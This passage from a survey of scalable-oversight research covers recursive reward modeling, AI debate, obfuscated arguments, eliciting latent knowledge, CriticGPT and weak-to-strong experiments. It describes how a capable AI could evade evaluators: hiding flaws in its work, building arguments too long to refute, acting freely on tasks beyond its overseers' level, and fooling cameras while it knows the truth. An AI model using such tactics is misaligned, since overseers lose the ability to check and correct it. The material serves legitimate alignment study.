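Peer review seems to regularly miss mistakes that could change how a reader interprets a paper's results. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built from OpenAI's GPT-5 model on 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS and two other leading machine learning venues. It looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 per cent of the papers, and a potentially substantive one in 30.8 per cent of those from NeurIPS. Most of the mistakes were minor, and some of the flags were false alarms.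 When the researchers checked 316 flags themselves, they confirmed 83.2 per cent.

Other researchers have planted errors in papers to test how many of the errors reviewers catch. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, one team put nine major errors into each of three articles and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the nine. *The Peer Review Process* summarises a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper, and no reviewer found more than five.

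Several reviewers together find more errors than one. If four reviewers each found a third of the errors and missed the rest at random, together they would find about 80 per cent. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, he had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged almost everything could have scored as well as a careful one.

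Critics of Leike's principle argue that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every problem. If reviewers would die for missing an error, hardly anyone would agree to review. Defenders reply that hardly anyone would write papers under that penalty either, and that delegating work only requires a reasonable chance of catching a bad result. How high that chance must be depends on how much damage one missed error can do, and a wrong theorem in a conference paper usually does far less damage than a wrong alignment method could.

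### Writing a program that halts

Computer science also has a counterexample to the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. A program halts if it eventually finishes. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word and stops, but it can be extremely hard to decide whether someone else's program halts. For example, a program could check each even number above 2 in turn and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been unable to settle that conjecture since 1742.

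Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the checker's answer, running for ever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "does not halt". The checker would be wrong about this program either way. A judge who has to assess any program cannot stick to the kinds they understand, as someone writing a program can.

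Defenders of the principle reply that people who delegate work can reject answers that are hard to judge. If a programmer hands over the Goldbach program, they can ask for one that obviously halts instead. A competent programmer can easily write one, so they lose little by rejecting whatever is hard to check.

This reply is weaker when the author wants to deceive, because the author can write a program that seems obviously to halt but doesn't, and the judge won't know to send it back. Defenders grant that attackers have an advantage, since an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the judge has to search everywhere, but they add that confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. In the Underhanded C Contest, for example, programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something malicious, and even laypeople can usually recognise the trick quickly once somebody points it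 out.

Critics answer that confirming one flaw does not show that no others remain. They add that the lack of recorded tricks too subtle to recognise means little, because nobody would have noticed them. Defenders respond that people can at least look for tricks that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm. In software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, but much alignment research has no equivalent independent test.

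### Faults that buyers do not notice

The example of consumer products has been disputed. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) used objects in his house to explain why he disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expects AI to take over much of the work on alignment. Wentworth believes that if he picked an object at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He gave the example of getting a sore neck at his desk and working out only later that the position of his chair and screen had made him hold his neck at an awkward angle. He expects delegated alignment research to have similar faults, because people will not know what to pay attention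 to.

Christiano did not reply under the post, but others defended his position. They argued that he had claimed only that judging is easier than making, whereas Wentworth had attacked the claim that judging is easy. On this view, hidden faults in a refrigerator count against Christiano's claim only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another reader pointed out that people can tell whether a water bottle leaks without knowing how to make one. One defender also said that Christiano does not think all judging is easy, and that he takes hiring seriously because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

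Wentworth replied that a single property can be enough to make delegation fail, if people's survival depends on it and they cannot easily verify it. His examples included whether an AI system is deceiving people and whether it builds other AI systems. A defender answered that people can detect some forms of deception, and can learn from them how often a training method produces deceptive systems. They could then stop using the method until they understood it better. Wentworth thought there was a significant chance that people could successfully hand most alignment work to AI, but he did not expect it to work in most cases.

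The defenders' argument is stronger for household goods, since buying a mediocre refrigerator makes far more sense than building one. But Wentworth's point about survival concerns fatal faults, not the tolerable ones of a mediocre refrigerator.

When readers also asked about P and NP, Wentworth answered that most practical problems are not in NP, because nobody can write down the test that a solution has to pass. He could not write one even for which refrigerator would suit him best in the long run. If a product depends on the work of 100 people and fails at launch, one of them may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was at fault. Another reader objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the mathematical sense, so P and NP don't apply to it. If that is right, Leike's formal examples apply only to the parts of alignment research that people can state formally.

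Another participant thought that whether judging is easier than making depends on the scale of the task. When a colleague writes the next step of this person's program, following the colleague's work can be more trouble than writing the step alone. Reviewing a complete feature is much quicker than writing it, but judging whether it was the right feature requires knowing the plan for the whole project. This person would also rather decide the company's direction than assess somebody else's decision about it. Alignment research also involves decisions at all of these levels, and Leike's examples fit best where somebody has already settled what the finished work should do.

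### Whether people would adopt a human solution

Leike's fallback argument is that if people could not evaluate proposals, a human solution would convince nobody either. The argument depends on the assumption that people will reject proposals they can't evaluate, not on any of these comparisons.

Critics think AI developers are more likely to adopt a bad solution, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Even mathematicians can be convinced by a flawed argument. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ, and mathematicians generally accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

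The critics' main example is cryptography, where people have trusted many systems that others later broke. One critic guessed that designing AES, a cipher used worldwide, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning how to recognise a good cipher, including discovering the kinds of attack a designer has to guard against. Nobody has proved that AES is secure. Formal definitions do not remove the difficulty, because people still rely on informal arguments that the definitions capture what they care about.

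Defenders of Leike's principle answer that recognising a good cipher is still easier than designing one, and recognising an attack is easier than inventing it. They think many of the historical failures had fairly obvious gaps, which cryptographers would have looked into if they had had as much labour as AI could supply. Kempe's proof gives them some support, since mathematicians accepted Heawood's objection once he made it.

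The critics conceded some of this, but thought that cryptography is easier than alignment and that philosophy is a closer comparison. They also asked how anyone would know when to stop looking for flaws and switch the system on. Cryptographers can keep attacking a cipher for decades after people start using it, and replace it when someone finds a weakness, but a company that relies on a flawed method to align a very capable system may not be able to correct the mistake.

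## How AI help was meant to keep evaluation ahead

OpenAI's plan depended on giving evaluators help that improves as AI systems do. Leike favoured recursive reward modeling (RRM), in which people judge each AI assistant with the help of a simpler one. The method dates from his time at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an AI system should learn from its user what counts as success and then train to achieve it.

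RRM resembles iterated amplification, which OpenAI's August 2022 post also named. In the usual version of iterated amplification, people split a task into smaller questions, AI assistants answer them, and a model learns to imitate the combined answer. In RRM, the model attempts the whole task by any method, and people split up only the work of judging the result. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that the usual version of iterated amplification, unlike RRM, gains nothing from evaluation being easier than generation.

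### The levels

Leike explained the recursion in his February 2023 talk using his usual example of an AI-written codebase. Level 1 in his scheme covers the tasks that people can reliably evaluate without help, for which ordinary RLHF is enough. Reporting a bug is one of these tasks, because a person can check a specific report directly. People can therefore train a bug-finding assistant by rewarding correct reports.

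Writing the codebase is a level 2 task. People can't reliably evaluate the code on their own, but they can with an assistant trained only on level 1 tasks. If the assistant found every bug, someone who could not have written the code could still judge it.

At level 3, people can't directly check the assistant's help either. Proving that a bug exists may take a complicated test case, which may itself be faulty. Judging the test is then a level 2 task, so people need another assistant to look for errors in it. Each further level adds an assistant in the same way.

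Leike also described what levels 2 and 3 would let people certify about alignment research. The entry for level 1 follows from its definition.

| Level | Who judges | What people can certify about a piece of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People alone | It has no flaw that they can find themselves |
| 2 | People with an assistant trained on level 1 tasks | It has no flaw that they could confirm if somebody pointed it out |
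| 3 | People with an assistant trained on level 2 tasks | No research refutes it that is itself free of flaws they could confirm |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 could make a large difference. In Leike's example of a weakness planted through random numbers, an assistant could explain the trick, and the evaluator could then repeat the training with different random numbers.

Rewarding the assistant for confirmed bug reports discourages false alarms, but when it reports nothing, people can't tell whether the code has no bugs or the assistant missed one. Leike acknowledged that people might not find all the problems this way.

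Checking every step would also take a lot of work. If a codebase led to ten bug reports and each report's test led to ten complaints, people would have 100 complaints to settle. Leike expected people to follow the chain all the way down only with a certain probability, so that any piece of help might be fully checked. He added that the dependencies must not form a loop, since a system can't help judge the assistant that is judging it.

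Leike did not expect RRM to work for arbitrarily hard tasks. It only had to let people supervise a lot of alignment research, and he agreed with a member of his audience that level 2 alone would go very far. He guessed that human institutions already evaluate at a mixture of levels and do it worse at higher ones. Economic policy was his example of something that people may have no good system for judging. Some tasks might not be on any level, and people could not supervise those, but he hoped that research inside the hierarchy might include a method for aligning AI on them.

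Leike's main worry was that nobody knows which level a task is on. A capable system might understand this much better than its trainers do. If the training was only good enough for level 3 and the system recognised a level 4 task, it could do whatever it wanted on that task without being caught. He said he did not know how people would establish a task's level, and he called this one of the core difficulties because they would have to know it for each alignment proposal. An evaluator judging a task above the level they can handle still sees a proposal, some objections and some answers, and may feel just as confident in the verdict.

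### The levels in symbols

Let x be a proposal, and let φ(x) mean that a person accepts it after looking at it alone. A system at level 1 has to find a proposal that the person accepts:

∃x φ(x), or "there is an x such that φ(x)".

At level 2 an assistant also produces a flaw y, and φ(x, y) means that the person still accepts x after considering y. The goal becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or "there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)".

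The person does not have to consider every possible flaw in x. The assistant's job is to find the most serious flaw y, and if the person still accepts x after hearing about it, lesser flaws would not have changed the verdict. At level 3, a defence z can answer the flaw, which gives ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z).

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used the same formulas to link AI supervision to computer science. If φ is a quick computer check instead of a person, the level 1 formula describes the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Each additional letter gives a class that contains the previous one and that most computer scientists believe is larger. If the number of letters can grow with the size of the question, the formula describes PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes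 perfect play in any board game of limited length.

In theory, a weak judge can supervise much stronger systems. The result assumes that the systems always find the strongest possible move and that the judge's check is never wrong. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy and left the question of whether people are good enough judges to be tested by experiment.

### Critique and debate

An audience member at Leike's talk described often hearing physicists make claims about quantum gravity that an outsider couldn't judge, and learning to get two of them to argue with each other. Debate applies this idea to AI. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, but both may give the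 same answer, so the rules don't force either to defend something false. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" is the question of where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge follows only this one line of argument instead of comparing every destination in every respect. If both systems have chosen their best arguments, the winning answer is the one that would have won the full comparison.

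They also showed how this works for a question with an exact answer, such as how many prime numbers there are below a million. One system states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first system then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge can tell who was lying by checking whether that number is prime, without having to count the primes.

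Critique is a one-sided version of debate. One model writes an output, another points out a flaw, and a person decides whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. This is level 2 of recursive reward modeling (RRM). Nobody answers the critic, so the person can reject good work over a false objection that sounds convincing. In debate, the first model can reply, which takes the exchange to level 3 and beyond. RRM trains assistants in order, from easier tasks to harder ones, whereas debate trains systems against each other so that they improve together, as Go programs do when they play against copies of themselves.

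Suppose a model proposes a lie detector for language models, which reads a model's internal activity and flags dishonest answers. It reports that the detector caught 95 of 100 lies. The judge knows little about such detectors and sees nothing wrong. An opposing model objects that all 100 lies came from a model that had been instructed to lie, so the detector may only have learned to recognise the instruction. With critique alone, the exchange would end here, and the judge would have to guess how serious the problem is. In a debate, the proposer can answer that the detector also caught 91 of 100 lies told without any instruction. The opponent then claims that 80 of the questions behind those lies were also used to train the detector. The judge can check this claim by comparing two lists of questions, without understanding how the detector works.

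The debate ends well because it reaches a record that the judge can inspect and neither side can alter. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. If the opponent is right, the judge learns only that the evidence for the detector is bad, and the detector may still work.

Irving and colleagues were unsure how well people could judge harder material. They imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One system claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to one logical step whose terms the judge doesn't understand. The judge might still see whether the step follows, but they expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on this. They also worried about arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence,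 since a debate follows only one of them. When a question is too hard, they wanted judges to reward a system that successfully argues that nobody can settle it in the time available. An honest admission of ignorance does no harm, but a successful lie could be disastrous, which is also why Leike cared more about precision than recall. Debaters might also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of telling the truth.

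### Arguments too long to refute

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, challenged the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, using results from debates between people about physics questions. Barnes and Christiano had stopped several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, some debaters used a vague term and later chose whichever meaning suited them. In a debate between AI systems, the opponent could counter this by questioning a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, which would not know how the debate had gone since. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that something is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

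Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers, without revealing which ones. A dishonest debater who wants to declare it prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a number this size. The dishonest debater can then split whichever claim the opponent picks into two narrower ones, and so on. When the honest debater presents the proof that the quick test works, the dishonest one can reply that it must contain an error somewhere too. The judge sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it is wrong but can't say where.

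Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They worried more that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and that these looked much like honest ones. To defend any false claim F, a dishonest debater chooses another statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Splitting each of them in a similar way gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and an honest debater who picks one at random to challenge will nearly always pick a true one.

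They concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough that a search would find any flaw, or robust enough to survive unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions rest on neither kind. An expert can have good reason, from long experience, to be 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They expected iterated amplification to have the same weakness, because the model can split a task into questions it cannot answer.

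In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike answered that people could easily supervise the prime number example with recursive reward modeling (RRM). The assistant would explain how the quick test works, and people would accept the result as enough evidence without seeing a factor. He agreed that RRM works badly on tasks where evaluation isn't easier than generation, and said this was why it matters that the principle holds for alignment research.

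This deals with the case that Barnes and Christiano had already set aside. There is no quick test for their physics arguments. Leike's broader rule, that people should throw out work whose author can't support it, offers some protection. But an obfuscated argument appears to have support, and nearly every step that a judge inspects is correct. If people applied the rule strictly and rejected every argument too long to check in full, they would also lose sound proposals that only a long argument can justify.

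### Knowledge that a model cannot show

A model may also know something that it can't, or won't, express in a form people can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that guards a diamond in a vault. The model learns to predict what the vault's cameras will show, and a planning program uses those predictions to pick actions that should keep the diamond on camera. Some of those actions might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. The prediction model would, in some sense, know this, because it has to represent what the picture does to predict the video.

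People could try training the model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They can reward correct answers only where they know the truth themselves. In those cases, the model earns the same reward whether it reports what it predicts has happened or what a person watching the video would believe. The two answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when the answer matters. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy ARC had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would give bad answers even though it had the information to answer well. ARC also doubted that giving AI help to the people who reward the answers would solve the problem in the worst case.

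Leike described a version of the problem that would affect RRM directly. A model might predict the effects of drugs on the body very accurately without being able to explain its predictions. It could design a drug that works, but people with an equally capable assistant could check the drug's safety only by running trials, which would miss side effects that take many years to appear. Evaluating the drug would be no easier than designing it.

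Leike's answer was again to discard what the model can't justify. He imagined a model whose code relies on an unexplained hunch that some number is prime. The assistant points out that there is no evidence for this, and people throw the code away. This works whether the hunch is right or the model is trying to slip in a bug. The drawback is that people may have to use slower code or do the task themselves, even though the model could have done it well. Leike thought automated alignment research could tolerate this alignment tax too.

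Leike also argued that if models often recognised flaws without putting them into words, the problem should already be visible. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes his team's test for it. A model writes several answers, and the researchers select the best one in two ways. One way uses a discriminator, a model trained to predict whether an answer has a flaw, and the other selects the answer whose written critiques are least severe. If the discriminator's choices are much better, the system can recognise flaws that its critiques leave out. Leike called this difference in quality the discriminator-critique gap. He had found it surprisingly small, and his team had since struggled to produce a clear case of the problem even in tasks built to show it. But he worried that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

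The measure favours the critiques, which makes the small gap less reassuring. A person checked whether each critique was valid, and the discriminator had no such help. On three simple tasks the critiques even picked better answers than the discriminator did. A discriminator also has to learn from answers labelled as good or flawed, and the danger is greatest where nobody can supply those labels. Leike also hoped that methods for reading a model's internal state might show which statements it represents as true, and that automated researchers might help solve the problem. He expected the most difficult obstacles to alignment to be elsewhere.

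### What later theory adds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the 2018 theory of debate required the honest debater to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, far more than any computer could manage. They designed rules under which an honest debater with realistic computing power can always win, even if the dishonest one has far more. In return, the honest debater has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge. For a codebase, this means documenting how and why every piece of it works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Splitting the argument up and exploring only one path, as the original debate does, brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

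Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the short path while avoiding obfuscation. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks the claim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that claim. In the last round, a person judges directly. If the prover named the right direction, it gets a larger reward the further off the estimator was.

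The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 points and the prover gains little. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. In a code review, the estimator can doubt a section of code without naming a bug, and the prover has to answer with tests showing that the code works.

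Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results. An honest prover can always win if it can answer every smaller claim it relies on and if its argument is stable, a condition explained below. A dishonest prover, even one with an unstable or obfuscated argument, loses on average to an estimator that uses not much more computing power than the prover. The system therefore fails by rejecting good arguments, which is the kind of error Leike preferred. The second result is also relevant to his worry about levels, because it limits a prover's average reward by how often its answers are right. Low rewards during training would therefore be a sign that a type of question is too hard to supervise this way, but high rewards are reassuring only if the estimator has learned to play well.

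An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. In the paper's example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning that claim means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 100, because if a different step fails each time, a 1 per cent chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion wrong every time. Long mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, and the paper suggests having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for parts that rest on many pieces of evidence.

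The guarantees come with further limits:

- The estimator's computing power has a proven upper bound that grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims in each split. One factor in it is 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is that number. It is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.
- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of building one needs the true answers in advance. Nobody can carry it out, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.
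- The results hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular proposal.
- People make the last judgement in each debate. The authors leave open what to do if those judgements are wrong in a systematic way, or if debaters hide information in the smaller claims.

The first published version also had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the six authors found and corrected it. The paper contains no experiments. Some researchers who admired the mathematics thought it should not much change anyone's view about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

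The protocol's usefulness for alignment research depends largely on whether the arguments are stable. If a company claims that its system is safe because several independent safeguards would each stop a disaster, a mistake about one of them does little damage to the conclusion. If it claims that the system is safe because a training method worked at every one of 50 stages, a single mistake is enough to undermine the conclusion. The protocol could support the claim about safeguards, but it would reject the claim about training even if that claim were true.

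## Experiments on AI-assisted evaluation

Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have tested simpler versions of these methods, usually a single round of critique or a short debate. Most of their experiments compare judges with and without AI help, which shows whether the help works but doesn't directly test Leike's claim that alignment research is easier to judge than to produce.

### Flaws in summaries

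William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI described an early test in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They gave paid raters a passage, a question about it, such as what the story's setting is, and a short answer, and asked them to write as many criticisms of the answer as they could think of. Some raters also saw eight criticisms from a model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The answers came from the model, a person answering honestly, or a person who had deliberately hidden a flaw in the answer.

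Raters with a model's help found about 50 per cent more flaws. They found something wrong with 78 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 54 per cent without help. Raters might have accepted false complaints because a model suggested them, but the misleading answers could be used to check this because their writers knew the hidden flaw. Raters found that flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The writers also considered 71 per cent of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73 per cent of the unassisted raters', so most of the extra flaws were real.

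Even with AI help, raters missed the hidden flaw more often than they found it. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, and the help did not save time. The task was fairly easy, taking about ten minutes at most. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the result surprisingly strong for a model that was not superhuman. He suggested that the raters might not have been very careful, or that even weak models are good at noticing random flaws. If the raters were careless, the same help would add less for a careful expert.

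Recursive reward modeling assumes that people can judge a criticism more easily than the work it criticises. Raters comparing two criticisms agreed with each other about 75 per cent of the time, no more often than when they compared two answers. By this measure, criticisms were as hard to judge as answers. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, though, and the raters did find more of the hidden flaws when they had criticisms to help them.

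Saunders and colleagues also tested whether criticism keeps up as models improve. The share of summaries in which raters could find no flaw rose from under 15 per cent for the weakest models to over 30 per cent for the strongest. Larger models' summaries were harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than the summaries did. The results were less consistent on four artificial tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. The researchers saw no strong reason to believe the favourable trend was fundamental.

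### Flaws that a model detects but does not name

The same experiments produced the discriminator-critique gap. The discriminator chose better answers than the written critiques did on summaries and on a logic puzzle.

The gap on summaries did not shrink in larger models, so Saunders and colleagues concluded that even the larger models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. Leike, however, found the gap's small size encouraging. The measurement can support either reading because the researchers mostly had the model choose between only two answers. If no two answers tie, a perfect discriminator choosing the better of two would beat a randomly chosen answer 75 per cent of the time, while one that knew nothing would do so 50 per cent of the time. The gap therefore cannot exceed 25 percentage points, and it could matter more when a model chooses among thousands of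 proposals.

A gap can exist even if the model is not hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a discriminator might have learned that a particular writer makes many mistakes, recognise that writer's style, and correctly predict a flaw without knowing what it is.

### The test with damaged answers

Anyone who wants to measure whether AI help works needs a task that is real, too hard for people to judge alone, and has a known right answer. These requirements conflict, because if people can't judge the task, they usually don't know the right answer either. In his February 2023 talk, Leike described a way around this, which he credited to Saunders:

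1. Take a real request and a model's response to it, such as an answer from ChatGPT.
2. Damage the response by adding a subtle flaw. A person or an AI system can do this.
3. Show each judge either the original or the damaged version, chosen at random, but never both.
4. Give some of the judges AI help and compare how often each group finds the flaw.

The researchers don't need to know how good the original was, only that the damaged version is worse. In the main alternative, sandwiching, non-experts use AI help to try to match experts' answers. Leike considered sandwiching useful but less general, because it only works on tasks where researchers can find experts they trust.

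An audience member pointed out that judges might detect signs of editing instead of the flaw itself. Leike agreed that this could be difficult to prevent. If an AI system adds the flaws, an assistant of the same type may be able to predict what they look like, and it would then score well without being any better at finding natural mistakes. Flaws that people add are sometimes too easy to find.

By July 2024, Leike had left OpenAI but still saw the choice of flaws as the method's main weakness. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) proposed training models to undermine the evaluation with flaws as subtle and severe as possible. This test would be closer to the danger the plan has to guard against, a capable system that deliberately tries to get bad work approved.

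### Critics that find bugs

OpenAI's Superalignment team used answers with deliberate errors to train an assistant as well as to test it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and describe each one. They asked the contractors to make sure that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used those rankings to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, with RLHF.

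The team compared CriticGPT with human reviewers from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. Contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human reviewers' more than 80 per cent of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's 63 per cent of the time. This last comparison somewhat favoured the human reviewers, because the sample contained only bugs that a human rater had already noticed.

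The reviewers wrote short reviews and sometimes did not know the programming libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models. The result therefore applies to the people who supplied OpenAI's training signal and might not apply to the best programmers.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false alarms, and the team didn't know which balance of precision and recall would produce the best training data. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft, they wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, with fewer false alarms than the model alone. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. This fits Leike's view that confirming a bug is easier than finding one, because the model did most of the searching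 and the reviewers decided which of its claims were true.

The team also trained critics without inserted bugs, and these performed much worse. When contractors didn't know of a particular bug in the code, they agreed less about which critique was better, and the researchers suspected that this had weakened the training signal. This is a problem for applying the method to alignment research. Contractors could train a good critic partly because they had been told what was wrong with the code, but nobody has a list of the flaws in a new alignment proposal.

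McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked people to look again with the help of its critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, people found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of the "flawless" answers. Part of the difference may be because CriticGPT selected which answers people looked at again, and part because its critiques persuaded them.

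Catching more bugs is useful only if it helps people reach the right verdict, and Leike's 2024 talk described a more direct test of whether critics help them do so. People judged whether a model's solution to a coding task was correct without being able to run the code. The researchers knew the answer from tests they had run. Judges with a critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". He hoped that a critic built on a stronger model would show a clearer effect.

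### Training models to write answers that people can check

Leike also described an experiment that changed the work people had to judge instead of giving them an assistant. His team trained two models, called provers, on primary-school mathematics problems. One had to solve each problem correctly and the other incorrectly, and each had to get a small verifier model to accept its solution as correct. The verifier learned to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones. Unlike in debate, the provers did not respond to each other.

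The researchers then showed the honest prover's solutions to people, who had 45 seconds for each because the problems were easy. As training went on, people judged more solutions correctly and needed less time. When the researchers trained a model only to get the answer right, people's accuracy fell. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on human approval, people also became worse at spotting mistakes.

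The model became less capable as it learned to write solutions that people could check, and it solved far fewer problems than the researchers thought it could. Leike attributed this to the design, which made the model reason and explain in the same text, and suggested letting it reason privately before writing an explanation. This might recover some of the lost ability, but people would then be judging an explanation that the model wrote after its reasoning.

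### Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

If AI help can't make evaluation reliable enough, a strong model might still learn what its supervisors meant despite their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by replacing the human supervisor with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on these imperfect labels. They compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct answers.

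Their measure is the share of the performance gap that weak supervision recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score of the copy trained on correct answers − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the copy 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

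On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed, raised the recovered share from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 for the largest student and the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, results were poor when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, but they improved when the researchers used models of intermediate size, each supervising the next, much as Leike hoped to align one generation of AI with the help of the previous one. Using intermediate models made little difference on the language questions and none on the third task, reward modeling.

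The third task used people's choices between ChatGPT responses, so it is the closest to evaluation. The student usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20 per cent. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models smarter than the people who rate them, though he cautioned that people differ from small models.

Students also copied more of the supervisor's mistakes the longer they trained. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have increased the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but the researchers could only find that moment by checking against the right answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with mathematical theory. It finds that the main limits come from the supervisor's errors and the training objective, and it warns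 against training the student for too long on weak labels.

Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways their experiments may be easier than the real problem. The large models were trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text will exist for superhuman work. Future models may also be better at imitating human judgement, including its mistakes, than today's models are at imitating a small model. The results give some hope that strong models can correct a supervisor's mistakes, but they don't show how anyone could tell whether this had happened without knowing the right answers.

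### Debate with weaker judges

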